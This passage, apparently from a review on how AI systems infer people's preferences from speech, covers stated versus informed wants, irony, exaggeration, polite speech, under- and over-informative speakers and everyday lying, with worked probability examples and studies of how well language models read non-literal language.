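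An agent may follow a user's mistaken suggestion even when the user has stated the goal. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) took tasks from six existing benchmarks, kept the goal, and added a plausible but wrong suggestion, such as "I think you need to update" a particular file. All five models did worse on most benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on command-line tasks fell from 67% to 36%, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 68% to 62%. The one exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which did slightly better on one set of coding tasks. The agents could have checked the suggestion against the files or data available to them, so they often failed because they didn't test the user's belief.

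### Stated wants and informed wants

Telling Ruth where the cakes are changes her request but not her wish for lemon. The case is harder when the want itself rests on a false belief. Suppose Ruth asks for the carrot cake because she thinks it has no nuts, but it contains walnuts. Carrot cake is worth 3 to her without nuts and −5 with them, and lemon cake is worth 1. Her stated want is the carrot cake, but her informed want, the one she would have if she knew about the walnuts, is the lemon cake.

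The argument for acting on her informed want is that it follows from the reward function she already has. She asked for the best cake given her beliefs, but with true beliefs the same rewards favour lemon. An assistant that brings the carrot cake leaves her with a reward of −5 instead of 1. If it also takes the request at face value, it will record that she likes walnut cake and repeat the mistake next week. The two benchmarks support this argument, because they score an agent on whether it solves the user's underlying problem. *SIGMA* (2026), which sets out rules for how a model should behave, does too, warning that a literal reading can satisfy a request and still fail the person.

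One reason to act on Ruth's stated want is that nobody observes what she would want if she were informed, so the assistant has to guess how far her wish depends on her belief. She may have mentioned nuts in passing and love carrot cake anyway, and people are often poor judges of why they chose something. Including beliefs in the model also makes it easy to explain away a request. For almost any request and any reward function, some false belief would explain why a speaker with that reward function made that request, so a learner free to assume such beliefs can attribute to Ruth whatever wants it judges reasonable.

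Contested beliefs make this worse. Someone may keep kosher because she believes that God commands it. A machine that considered the belief false could conclude that she would eat anything if she were informed, and order her food accordingly. *SIGMA* also tells models to respect people's autonomy over matters that are theirs to decide, which plainly include what she eats.

When the assistant can speak to Ruth, it should often tell her about the walnuts and let her choose. Let p be the probability that her wish depends on there being no nuts, and suppose that otherwise she doesn't mind them, so the carrot cake is still worth 3. Bringing the carrot cake is worth 3 − 8p on average, and bringing lemon is worth 1. Telling her is worth 3 − 2p on average, minus a penalty for interrupting her. If that penalty is 0.5, telling her is best when p is between about 8% and 75%. If the assistant can't reach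 her, it should bring lemon when p is above 25%.

This agrees with another rule in *SIGMA*, that a model should often ask when a request seems to rest on a mistake, but should act on its best guess when asking would be more trouble than it is worth. But telling someone about a mistake works only if she accepts the correction. Wu and colleagues found that agents did even worse with simulated customers who would approve a better solution only after a detailed explanation.

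Ruth might hear about the walnuts and still ask for the carrot cake. Either she doesn't believe the assistant or she minds walnuts less than it thought, and the assistant can't tell which from the request alone. It can cut a slice and show her. If she won't look and insists on the cake, the assistant can bring it, but it shouldn't yet record that she likes walnuts. No similar demonstration is available for the woman who keeps kosher. If she has heard the objections and still wants a kosher meal, the assistant has no good reason to order anything else.

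## Irony, exaggeration and other non-literal speech

A speaker can be right about the world and about her own wants, have no wish to mislead anyone, and still say something literally false. People exaggerate, say the opposite of what they mean and soften their opinions, and they expect listeners to notice. Such remarks test the assumption that speaker and listener understand the words the same way, because they mislead only a listener who doesn't know how the speaker is using her words.

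| What Ruth says | What a literal learner infers | What she probably means |
|---|---|---|
| "I would kill for a coffee" | A coffee is worth more to her than someone's life | She would like a coffee soon |
| "Great, another meeting" | She wants more meetings | She wants fewer |
| "It's fine", about a cake that a colleague baked | She would be content to have it again | She doesn't like it much and doesn't want to hurt him |

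The learner correctly infers that Ruth wants coffee but greatly overestimates how much. It also gets her opinion of the meeting backwards, so an assistant that relied on it would fill her calendar with meetings. The basic rational speech act model makes the same mistakes because it assumes that speakers never say anything false. If the listener is certain that Ruth would not commit murder for a drink, her remark about coffee has probability zero in every state he considers possible, and the formula gives no answer.

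### Which question is she answering?

Kao, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Nonliteral understanding of number words*, solved this by modelling a listener who is unsure which question the speaker is answering, which linguists call the question under discussion. Suppose a friend asks about Ruth's new kettle and she says, "It cost a thousand pounds." She may be telling him the price or how she feels about it. He can learn how she feels even though the sentence is false, because anyone who had paid £1,000 for a kettle would think it too expensive.

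Let s be the price, a whether Ruth finds it too expensive, and g the question she is answering. The three formulas become

Literal listener: L₀(s, a | u) = P(a | s) if u names the price s, and 0 otherwise

Speaker: S₁(u | s, a, g) ∝ L₀(the true answer to g | u) × exp(−cost(u))

Pragmatic listener: L₁(s, a | u) ∝ P(s) × P(a | s) × Σ_g P(g) × S₁(u | s, a, g)

The speaker now cares only whether the literal listener would get the right answer to her question, not what else he would believe. In this example, a kettle can cost £30, £100 or £1,000, Ruth can name any of these prices without effort, and the friend thinks the two questions are equally likely.

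| Price | Share of kettles | Chance that the buyer finds it too expensive | Friend's belief after "It cost £1,000" |
|---|---|---|---|
| £30 | 70% | 10% | 29% |
| £100 | 29% | 50% | 60% |
| £1,000 | 1% | 100% | 11% |

If Ruth is answering the question about the price, she states the true price. If she is expressing annoyance, she chooses among the three prices in the ratio 10 : 50 : 100, according to how strongly each suggests annoyance, so she says "£1,000" ten times in sixteen, whatever she paid. The friend's weight for £100 is therefore 0.29 × 0.5 × 0.625, or about 0.091. His weight is 0.044 for £30 and 0.016 for £1,000, where the second figure includes the chance that she is simply reporting the price. He concludes that the kettle probably cost £100, and he is sure that she found it too expensive, which he had thought only 22.5% likely before she spoke. For a learner trying to infer what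 Ruth wants, her feeling about the price is usually more useful than the price itself.

This inference relies on knowing what kettles cost. A friend who thought that 30% of kettles cost £1,000 and 20% cost £100 would be 84% sure that she had paid £1,000.

The extension also makes the friend less sure of true statements. If Ruth says "It cost £30", he is 92% sure that it did, and if she says "It cost £100", he is only 61% sure. In the basic model, he would be certain in both cases. He is less sure in the extension because Ruth might be talking about her feelings and not care which number is true.

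### How people interpret prices

Kao and colleagues tested the model on electric kettles, watches and laptops. They asked 30 people how likely each item was to sell at various prices, and asked 30 people how likely a buyer at each price would be to find it expensive. These answers served as the model's priors. Another 120 people then read short scenes in which a friend asks a buyer whether an item was expensive and the buyer replies, for example, "It cost 1,000 dollars." These participants rated how likely the item was to have cost each of ten amounts between about 50 and 10,000 dollars.

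The less plausible a price was for an item, the more people treated it as an exaggeration. They also interpreted round numbers such as 500 more loosely than sharp ones such as 501. Kao and colleagues' model reproduces this difference by assuming that sharp numbers take more effort to say and that speakers may want to convey only an approximate price. Its predictions correlated at 0.968 with people's average ratings, although the researchers chose two of its parameters to fit those ratings. A version that assumed speakers only wanted to convey the exact price interpreted "The electric kettle cost 1,000 dollars" literally.

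In a second experiment, 160 people learned both what the buyer had paid and what he said he had paid. They thought he was more likely to find the item too expensive when he had overstated the price. The correlation here was 0.775, compared with 0.833 between two halves of the human data.

Exaggeration doesn't reliably show how strongly someone feels. *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language* separates "honest" exaggeration, which clarifies what the speaker means, from a "dishonest" kind that only adds emphasis. English speakers in an earlier survey named clarity and emphasis as their two main reasons for exaggerating. If Ruth says she would kill for a coffee, a window seat and a new stapler, a learner should compare these remarks with how she usually talks before it concludes that she wants coffee above everything else.

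### Irony about the weather

The price model cannot explain "Great, another meeting", because a speaker in that model who wants to show annoyance has no reason to choose a word that suggests pleasure. In *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather*, Kao and Goodman (2015) found that the model produces irony once the speaker can also aim to convey how strongly she feels, whether the feeling is good or bad. An annoyed speaker can then say "great" because it suggests a strong feeling, as "awful" does, while "fine" suggests a mild one.

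Suppose Ruth finds a meeting awful, tolerable or great, and can call it "awful", "fine" or "great". Half the time she uses the true word. The other half she conveys only the strength of her feeling, so she calls a tolerable meeting "fine" and calls an awful or great one either "awful" or "great" with equal probability. She therefore says "great" three times in four when she finds the meeting great, once in four when she finds it awful, and never when she finds it tolerable. An assistant that knows what people usually think of meetings might start by assigning a 60% probability to her finding it awful, 35% to tolerable and 5% to great. After hearing "great", it would assign 80% to awful and 20% to great.

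So the word "great" favours her finding the meeting great rather than awful by 3 to 1. The assistant concludes that she dreads the meeting only because, before she spoke, the assistant put the odds at 12 to 1 that she found it awful. If she had said "great" about lemon cake, and the assistant had started with 40% for great and 10% for awful, it would be 92% sure that she meant it.

Kao and Goodman tested their model with nine pictures of the view from a window, showing sunny, cloudy, and rainy or snowy weather. They first asked 49 people how someone looking out would rate the weather and what she would feel. Another 59 people read that a character named Ann had looked at one of these views with a friend and said "The weather is terrible!", or the same sentence with "bad", "ok", "good" or "amazing". These participants judged what Ann really thought of the weather, how she felt and whether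 she was being ironic. On a scale from not ironic to definitely ironic, they rated the irony of "terrible" at 0.90 for one sunny picture and 0.15 for one of the bad-weather pictures.

| Model | What Ann thinks of the weather | Whether her feeling is good or bad | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes her words literally | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Uses the picture and ignores her words | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
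| Leaves out strength of feeling | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Full model | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.66 |

The figures are correlations with people's judgements. The full model does best, but a model that ignores what Ann said does nearly as well at guessing her opinion of the weather, because everyone can see the weather. A learner inferring Ruth's opinion of meetings has no such visible evidence, only its general knowledge of people and whatever it has learned about Ruth.

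### Polite speech

When Ruth says "It's fine" about her colleague's cake, she may be trying to be honest and kind at once. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, modelled a speaker with both aims. In the simpler version of their model, she chooses words with the utility

U(w; s; φ) = φ × ln P(s | w) + (1 − φ) × E[V(s) | w] − cost(w)

Here s is how good the cake really is and w is what she says about it. The first term rewards her for leading the listener to the truth. In the second, V(s) is how much the listener would like s to be true, so she gains by making him think well of his cake, however good it is. The weight φ sets the balance between the two terms.

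A listener who doesn't know φ learns more from criticism than from praise. Suppose a poem is equally likely to deserve zero, one, two or three hearts. Half of all speakers care only about honesty, and the other half care only about kindness and call every poem amazing. If the poet hears "amazing", there is a 40% chance that the poem deserves three hearts. If he hears "terrible", he can be sure that it deserves none. He would be slightly less sure under Yoon and colleagues' full model, in which speakers also want to appear a certain kind of person. In that model, a speaker who wants to seem honest is more negative than one who simply is honest.

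The researchers asked 202 people what a character named Ann would say about someone's work, such as a poem, given how many hearts she thought it deserved and whether she wanted to be informative, kind, or both. Participants chose "It was" or "It wasn't", followed by "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When the work was poor and Ann wanted to be both informative and kind, they tended to choose phrases such as "It wasn't terrible", which spare the listener's feelings without claiming that the work is good.

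The full model accounted for 97% of the variation in people's choices, and a model of a speaker who cared only about informing the listener accounted for 83%. Yoon and colleagues warn that such figures can be misleading here because people almost never chose some phrases. A comparison that penalises flexible models provides better evidence, and in it the full model explained the data at least 50,000 times better than the next best. Participants predicted what Ann would say by choosing from eight phrases, so the study measures what people expect of polite speakers more directly than what they say themselves.

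How much a learner should allow for politeness depends on whom Ruth is talking to. She has little reason to be polite to a shopping website, but an assistant that reads her thank-you message to the colleague who baked the cake should expect some of the warmth to be meant to please him.

### What the extra readings cost

Each of these extensions lets the listener explain a false statement by assuming that the speaker had some aim other than telling the truth. The listener can then misread a sincere statement in the same way.

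In the meeting example, let t be the chance that Ruth is only conveying how strongly she feels. She then says "great" about a meeting she finds awful with probability t/2, and "awful" about one she finds great with the same probability. So t/2 takes the place of ε, the chance that a report is false. The word "great" favours a great meeting over an awful one by 19 to 1 if t is 10% and by 3 to 1 if t is 50%. If t is 100%, it is no evidence either way. Because t/2 can't exceed one half, this kind of irony weakens the assumption that people's reports are usually right, but can't make them usually wrong.

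Allowing for politeness further weakens the evidence from "great". If the assistant thinks Ruth is equally likely to be describing the meeting, conveying the strength of her feeling, or praising it out of kindness whatever she thinks of it, "great" favours a great meeting over an awful one by only 5 to 3. "Awful" still favours an awful meeting by 3 to 1, since a speaker who was being kind wouldn't say it.

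Some phrases mean their opposite more often than not. "Big deal" and "thanks a lot" are rarely sincere in an irritated voice. To understand them, the learner needs a reading that reverses the words. But if it could apply that reading to anything Ruth says, the reversed pair would fit her words again, so the learner still has to assume that people usually mean what they say.

Tone of voice can narrow the possibilities. Suppose Ruth says "great" in a flat voice 80% of the time when she dreads a meeting and 10% of the time when she is looking forward to it. If she sounds flat, the assistant's probability that she finds the meeting great falls from 20% to 3%. If she sounds bright, it rises to 53%. An assistant that reads only text lacks this evidence, though writing has signals of its own. According to *The Register Gap* (2026), Nigerian speakers often mark sarcasm by switching from Standard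 English into Pidgin, a signal that sarcasm tests built from English-only text don't capture.

Shared background helps a listener recognize irony, just as knowing the price of kettles helps a listener recognize exaggeration. Ruth can be ironic about the meeting because she expects her listener to know that she has already had four today. An assistant with access to her calendar can have this information too.

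The assistant can also narrow the possible readings by considering what people plausibly want, but this works against anyone with unusual tastes. Ruth's colleague Sam works alone all week and loves meetings. When he says "Great, another meeting", the assistant makes the same calculation as it did for Ruth and concludes that he dreads it. Three such remarks would raise its probability that he likes meetings to 69%, but only if it treats each remark as independently sincere or ironic. If it thinks he always jokes about meetings, it can keep dismissing what he says. Asking "Should I decline it?" would settle the matter sooner, because he would miss the meeting if he answered with a joke.

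### How well language models understand non-literal speech

A learner that uses a language model to interpret people inherits the model's judgement of when people are speaking literally. Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025), in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, repeated the price experiment with three 2024 models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models' estimates of what kettles, watches and laptops cost matched people's closely, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.93. But the models didn't use this background knowledge when interpreting what the buyer said. They mostly took it literally, and their interpretations correlated with people's at only 0.37 to 0.53. Showing them one worked example of the reasoning in Kao and colleagues' model raised these correlations to between 0.56 and 0.60.

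More recent models have improved on some of these tasks. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 language models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, on experiments originally run on people. For 15 of the experiments, the researchers also recruited new participants, whose results show how closely a model could be expected to match the original ones. On the number words, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the original results with an R² (the square of the correlation) of 0.39, compared with 0.79 for the new participants. On an experiment labelled "Yoon (2020)", most likely the polite-speech one, it reached 0.95, compared with 0.97 for the new participants. An R² of 0.39 is a correlation of about 0.62, so the newer model did better on prices than the 2024 models did without help, though the two studies scored them differently.

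Politeness may be easier for language models than exaggeration because the polite-speech task states the speaker's aim and offers eight phrases. In the price task, the model has to infer that the speaker may have another aim. Everyday requests and complaints differ in the same way, since "Can you open the window?" has one obvious purpose, while a complaint like "great" has several.

In one of the worst mismatches between people and models that Wu and colleagues report, a buyer says that his new laptop cost $51. People gave this price a probability of about 19% and spread the rest over other amounts. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 100% every time, and GPT-5.2 about 80% on average. Claude Opus 4.7 gave it 90% or more in half of its ten runs and rated all the prices equally in the other half. The price is implausibly low, so this is not exaggeration, and the researchers picked the example because it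 was extreme. Part of the gap may also come from how people use rating scales. Kao and colleagues had to correct for people's reluctance to use the ends of theirs.

Irony seems to be harder than indirect speech for small models. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025), three of them scored between 0.40 and 0.55 on irony with a simple prompt, and between 0.78 and 0.80 on indirect speech. A prompt that explained Grice's theory raised the irony scores to between 0.55 and 0.73, but it lowered all three models' scores on questions about deceit, by 0.02, 0.11 and 0.10. We would expect this if looking for hidden but cooperative meanings makes a model less likely to recognize a lie, although the study wasn't designed to test that.

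*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) compares how 211 students and several language models rated 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic or concerning. The models' ratings matched the students' better for plain and emotional sentences than for sarcasm, jokes and slang. A 31-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma series did not clearly match the students better than a 9-billion-parameter one. Apart from that newer Gemma model, most of the models are small or old, and similar ratings don't prove that a model would draw the right conclusion from a sarcastic remark.

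Gemini's certainty about the laptop is a bigger problem for a learner than the answer itself. Bayes' rule can't revise a probability of exactly 100%, so a learner that adopted that probability would still believe the laptop cost $51 after seeing a receipt for $510. The bargaining system described earlier caps its language model's scores before using them, and a learner that interprets what people say about their wants needs a similar safeguard.

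## How informative people are in practice

An assistant that understands Ruth's jokes and exaggerations can still misread her if it expects her to mention everything that matters and nothing else, as Grice's maxim of Quantity requires. The rational speech act model represents this maxim as a trade-off between how much extra words help the listener and the effort of saying them.

Suppose Ruth wants someone to move an apple that is lying on a towel. If only one apple is in view, "the apple" tells a literal listener which one she means, so adding "on the towel" takes effort and gains nothing. If there is a second apple elsewhere on the table, "the apple" gives the listener a 50% chance of picking the right one, and "the apple on the towel" raises that to 100%. This adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to her utility, so the longer phrase is worth saying if the effort of the extra words subtracts less than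 that. Because she chooses noisily, she will sometimes pick the worse phrase, but she should use the longer one less than half the time when there is only one apple, as long as extra words take some effort.

### Unneeded words

In Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira's (2006) *Do speakers and listeners observe the Gricean Maxim of Quantity?*, ten students looked at pictures and told a partner, who was secretly working for the experimenters, which objects to move. The students specified which apple they meant 98% of the time when there were two, and still added a description 30% of the time when there was only one.

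A strict reading of Grice's maxim doesn't allow for that 30%, but the speaker formula gives both figures with β = 6.8 and a cost of 0.12 for the extra words. This doesn't test the formula, since it has two adjustable numbers and only two results to match. The students also had a reason to be careful, because the experimenters had warned them that the partner's objects might be in a different arrangement.

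Listeners were fairly tolerant of the extra words. Another 22 students rated recorded instructions from 1 (incorrect) to 5 (perfect). With two apples in view, they gave an average of 2.8 to instructions that didn't specify which apple and 4.35 to those that did. With one apple, "Put the apple in the box" scored 4.91 and "Put the apple on the towel in the box" scored 4.30. In a follow-up, the scores were 4.64 and 4.21, a difference that could have been due to chance, and Engelhardt and colleagues concluded that listeners don't judge such over-descriptions as worse. However, the shorter instruction also scored higher in the follow-up's other comparison, 4.69 to 4.41. These scores fit a mild dislike of unneeded words better than they fit indifference.

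In a third experiment, the researchers tracked people's eyes as they followed the instructions. When people heard the longer instruction, they glanced at an empty towel nearby and took about 300 milliseconds longer to look at the box. They almost always moved the apple to the right place. The delay may come more from the grammar than from the unneeded information, because "put the apple on the towel" sounds like a complete instruction until the speaker goes on.

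Davies and Katsos (2013), in *Are speakers and listeners 'only moderately Gricean'?*, replied that people are sensitive to too much information as well as too little, and attributed the earlier result to features of the task. Davies and Katsos (2010) had already noted that speakers rarely over-describe when there are few objects and the differences between them are obvious. In *Are listeners 'fully' Gricean?*, the original team answered that it had never claimed that people ignore the maxim of Quantity completely. Both sides accept that people care about Quantity to some extent, but they disagree about how much people mind excess information.

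### Saying too little

The 98% figure comes from a task in which the speaker could see everything that mattered. People do worse when they have to keep track of what the listener doesn't know. In 1996, Horton and Keysar had speakers describe a figure such as a circle while a larger circle was also in view, sometimes only to the speaker. Speakers who had time to plan mostly avoided comparisons that the listener couldn't follow, such as "the small circle" when the listener could see only one. When they had to start speaking quickly, they no longer made this adjustment. In 2002, Keysar and Henly found that people who read ambiguous sentences aloud, trying to convey one meaning, overestimated how often listeners understood that meaning.

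*The universality of conversational postulates* (Keenan, 1976) describes a Malagasy-speaking community in Madagascar where people regularly give less information than their listeners need, although they have it. In one exchange, someone asks where a person's mother is and is told that she is either in the house or at the market. An English listener would normally conclude that the speaker doesn't know which. Keenan reported that Malagasy listeners usually don't, because news is scarce there and people who have some gain prestige by keeping it to themselves.

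Prince (1982), in *Grice and Universality*, argued that Keenan's own evidence supports Grice. People can regularly break a maxim and still have it, since Grice's theory is largely about what listeners infer when a speaker seems to break one. If withholding information brings prestige, listeners must notice that the speaker could have said more, so they must have some idea of how much she would ordinarily say. Prince also pointed out that, by Keenan's account, people in the community follow the maxim of being informative when information is easy to come by.

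Prince's case is weaker for another exchange, in which someone asks how to open a door and is told, "If one doesn't open it from the inside, the door won't open." Taken literally, this could be true even if the door doesn't open at all. Keenan did not report otherwise, so Prince assumed that the listener would infer that the door opens from the inside.

How often speakers follow the maxim matters more to a learner than whether their community has it. Suppose half of the people we might ask know where the mother is. If everyone who knows tells us, the answer "in the house or at the market" proves that the speaker doesn't know. If nine in ten of those who know give this vague answer instead, there is still a 47% chance that a speaker who gives it knows, so it is almost no evidence of ignorance. Keenan's examples are about news and practical facts, and people who guard these may still be open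 about what they want. But a learner that based the strength of its inferences on English speakers would have no grounds for expecting those inferences to hold in the community Keenan describes.

### Extra words as a safeguard

Speakers add some unneeded words more often than the basic speaker formula predicts. If the objects are a big blue pin, a big red pin and a small blue pin, "the small pin" is enough to identify the last one and "the red pin" the second. *When redundancy is useful* (Degen, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments in which speakers added the colour 79% of the time when size was enough, but added the size only 7% of the time when colour was enough. With any positive cost for extra words, the formula never makes an unneeded word more likely than not, so it cannot explain the 79% figure.

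Degen and colleagues solve this by dropping the assumption that a word is either true or false of an object. Each word instead has a degree of fit between 0 and 1. In their illustration, "small" has a fit of 0.8 to the small pin and 0.2 to the big ones, since people can disagree about what counts as small. "Blue" has a fit of 0.99 to a blue pin and 0.01 to a red one. The fit of a two-word phrase is the product of the two. The probability that a literal listener picks the small blue pin is then

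After "small": 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 67%

After "small blue": 0.792 / (0.792 + 0.198 + 0.002) = 80%

The colour word guards against the listener misjudging the sizes. For the red pin, "red" gives 98% and "big red" only 99%, so "big" is hardly worth adding. The paper's table shows a smaller gain for the small pin, from 48% to 50%, because its figures come from exponentiating the fits before scaling them to add up to one, and the stated formula doesn't include the exponentiation.

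To test the model, Degen and colleagues recruited 58 pairs of people online. One person in each pair typed whatever they liked to identify an object, and the other clicked on it. In the 2,076 messages they analysed, people mentioned unneeded colours far more often than unneeded sizes. They mentioned unneeded colours more often when the other objects varied more in colour. The same was true of size, though the effect was tiny. The model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with the averages for each type of scene.

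The same idea explains why, when only one banana is in view, people never mention its color if it is yellow, sometimes do if it is brown, and almost always do if it is blue. The word "banana" alone fits a yellow banana well but a blue one badly, so speakers add "blue".

A learner should therefore be careful about treating every word as a sign of what the speaker cares about. Suppose Ruth asks an assistant for "the small blue mug" from a shelf where only one mug is small, and the assistant later has to replace it and decide whether the colour matters to her. If people always mention a feature they care about, and mention others as often as the speakers did with the pins, Ruth is only 1.3 times as likely to say "blue" if she cares about the colour as if she doesn't. If colour had been enough to identify the mug, she would be 14 times as likely to add "small" if she cared about the size as if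 she didn't.

### Whether the explanation could fail

An explanation in which extra words are useful could perhaps justify any extra word. Degen and colleagues estimated the fits of colour and size words, along with β and two costs, from the same messages they wanted to explain. They found a β of about 31, which describes speakers who nearly always choose the best phrase. But the best phrase depends on the fits, and those were chosen to match what people said. For most unneeded words, some amount of noise would make the word worth saying, just as any reward function is compatible with any behaviour under some planner.

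Grice's theory faced a similar complaint early on. Prince reports that Kroch called it vacuous in 1972, because its terms are so vague that a listener could derive almost any conclusion from almost any sentence. Senft (2008) repeated the charge after fieldwork on the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, where he found two of the maxims, Quality and Manner, more or less irrelevant. These two criticisms conflict, as Prince had already noticed in comparing Kroch with Keenan, because a theory has to make definite claims before it can fail in a particular community.

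The noisy-words model makes more definite predictions than Grice's maxims. It uses five adjustable numbers for eighteen types of scene, so it can't explain each extra word separately. It also implies that the kind of word people add more often should be the kind whose use rises more as the scene becomes more varied, though these two findings could have been unrelated. A stronger test would be to ask one group of people how well "small" and "blue" fit each pin and use their answers to predict what another group says.

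Even if the model passes, it defends only half of the informativeness assumption. Noise gives speakers a reason to say more than they need to, but it can't explain why they leave out things the listener needs. Omissions matter more to a learner because it treats what people leave out as evidence about what they want.

### A flat with a missing requirement

Ruth asks an assistant to find her a flat with two bedrooms, a short walk from a station, for under £1,500 a month. She has a cat, but doesn't say that the landlord must allow it. She may have forgotten, or taken it for granted because her last three landlords didn't mind. A pragmatic listener reasons as he did about the cookies. She could have asked for a flat that allows cats and didn't, so she probably doesn't need one.

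Let r be the assistant's probability, before she speaks, that she has a particular requirement, and m the chance that she would mention it if she had it. If she never mentions requirements that she doesn't have,

P(she has it | she doesn't mention it) = r(1 − m) / (r(1 − m) + 1 − r)

The inference depends heavily on m. The results from the students with two apples suggest that m is 98%, but it may be lower when people talk to a chatbot. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a study that hired people to pass on complete instructions in a chat, and they conveyed everything only 34% of the time. If each instruction had four parts and people dropped parts independently, they would have mentioned each part about 76% of the time. They had the full instruction to work from, whereas Ruth has to remember her own requirements. For things she takes for granted, m could be as low as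 5%.

| Requirement | Before she speaks | Not mentioned, m = 98% | Not mentioned, m = 76% | Not mentioned, m = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows cats | 30% | 1% | 9% | 29% |
| Has hot water | 95% | 28% | 82% | 95% |

An assistant that expects Ruth to mention nearly everything becomes almost certain she has no cat and thinks she would probably be happy without hot water. People don't list hot water, for much the same reason that they don't say "the yellow banana". Even if Ruth had ended with "and that's all I care about", a human agent wouldn't have shown her a flat with only a cold tap.

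The rational speech act model can reproduce part of this. Mentioning hot water would raise the listener's probability from 95% to 100%, a gain of only ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05. Mentioning the cat would raise it from 30% to 100%, a gain of about 1.2. A speaker who weighs these gains against the effort of speaking mentions the cat and leaves out the hot water, and a listener who knows this infers nothing from her silence about hot water.

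The model fails when Ruth and the assistant disagree about what is too obvious to mention. The speaker in the formula knows the listener's prior exactly, so she can't wrongly assume that he already expects flats to allow cats. She also can't forget anything, because she compares every possible utterance before choosing one. To represent Ruth, a learner would need a separate m for each requirement that accounts for forgetting and for what she thinks is obvious.

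The assistant could also ask Ruth. "Anything else?" helps if she left the cat out to save effort, but not if she forgot it or thinks it is obvious. "Do you have any pets?" works in all three cases, though the assistant has to think of pets first. A "no" to that question is a statement about pets, so the assistant no longer has to guess what her silence meant.

### What people leave out when they ask AI systems for help

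Researchers can leave out information they later need to add when they ask AI systems to search the literature. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and such a system, and picked out 203 cases in which a researcher reworded a question after seeing the first answer. In 176 of them, the final question contained information that was missing from the first. Of these 176 first questions, 45% lacked the scope, such as a time period or population, 37% lacked a precise technical term and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as what to compare. The cases come from only three people and include only questions that someone chose to reword, so they don't show how often first questions are incomplete.

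Wen and colleagues then removed such details from questions in three existing benchmarks and gave both versions to three research systems. Answers to the shortened questions met the original needs less well, but their citations supported their claims about as often. The systems rarely noticed that something was missing, and when they did, they often carried on without asking. Their searches drew less on the user's words and more on what they had learned in training. In the flat example, a system would fall back on r, which works well for hot water but badly for Ruth's cat.

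Developers who write standing instructions for AI products also leave things out, partly because they expect the model to fill the gaps with common sense. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this expectation in *What Prompts Don't Say*, using 60 plausible requirements for three kinds of task, including travel advice. In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for those that apply only in some situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Ruth's need for a landlord who allows cats is also a requirement of this second kind, since most tenants don't have it.

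The three models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may guess better. Yang and colleagues also found that listing every requirement isn't a reliable remedy, because the models followed each one less well as the list grew. A person who has noticed this has a good reason to leave out some requirements, even ones she cares about.

People also struggle to be informative when they have time and a financial incentive. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between lotteries 13 times and then write instructions for an AI agent that might make similar choices for them, with real payments. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted their later choices correctly 71% of the time from the instructions, 74% from the 13 earlier choices, and 65% with neither. Two of the earlier choices, if well selected, were as useful for prediction as the full instructions.

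Part of the problem was the content of the descriptions. When Claude wrote the description from a person's choices, its predictions were right 73% of the time. Its descriptions averaged 1,546 characters and people's own averaged 239, so brevity may explain some of the difference. People may also not have known how to describe their attitude to risk, or may have described it wrongly. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) found this kind of error in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, where users ranked urgency as their main reason for wanting help although it had no bearing on their choices.

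Ellis and Huang also asked people whether they would rather have the agent follow their instructions or their past choices. Among those for whom one worked better, 56% picked it, which was not clearly better than guessing. If Ruth is no better at judging how well she has described the flat she wants, asking her whether she has told the assistant enough will not reveal that she left out her cat.

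## Insincere speakers

Ruth accidentally failed to mention her cat, but a speaker may also know what she wants, be able to say so, and choose to say something else. Ruth's invented walnut allergy did little harm, because it got her the cake she wanted. Lies do the listener more harm when they lead him to a choice that suits the speaker but not him.

### How often people lie

In *Lying in Everyday Life*, DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues (1996) had 77 students and 70 other adults keep diaries of their lies. The students recorded about two a day and the others about one. In *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The average was 1.65, but 59.9% of people reported none, and 5.3% told half of all the lies. Levine notes in *A Few Prolific Liars* that most people lie less often than the average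 person. The pattern is weaker over longer periods. In the student diaries, only one of the 77 went a week without a lie, and the seven who lied most told about a quarter of the total.

These figures depend on people reporting their own lies honestly. Serota and colleagues expected any error to be an undercount, but they were reassured that their survey average was in line with the diary averages. However, the diaries are self-reports too. Serota and Levine (2014) cite a study by Halevy, Shalvi and Verschuere in which self-reported lying correlated with other measures of lying. That suggests the surveys can be used to distinguish frequent liars from infrequent ones, but it doesn't show that the counts are right.

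The uneven distribution of lies across people matters when a learner receives several statements from one person. Suppose 5% of people lie in 20% of their statements and everyone else lies in 1%, so that the 5% tell about half of all lies. If Ruth says she prefers lemon to chocolate, the odds that she means it are 50 to 1. If she says so three times, a learner that assumes everyone lies at the average rate puts the odds at about 127,000 to 1. A learner that allows for frequent liars puts them at only 2,400 to 1, because if the first statement was a lie, Ruth is probably a frequent liar and so more likely to lie again.

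How often people lie also depends on what they have to gain. Serota and colleagues cite an estimate that applicants lie in 28% to 75% of job interviews, and a study in which 82% of students had lied to their parents within a year about at least one of six topics, such as money or friends. In a poll for a popular book, 90% of people admitted to being deceitful about something on a list, most often their true feelings. Feelings are close to what a learner of preferences asks about, so the low daily average may understate how often people would lie to it.

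### Believing by default

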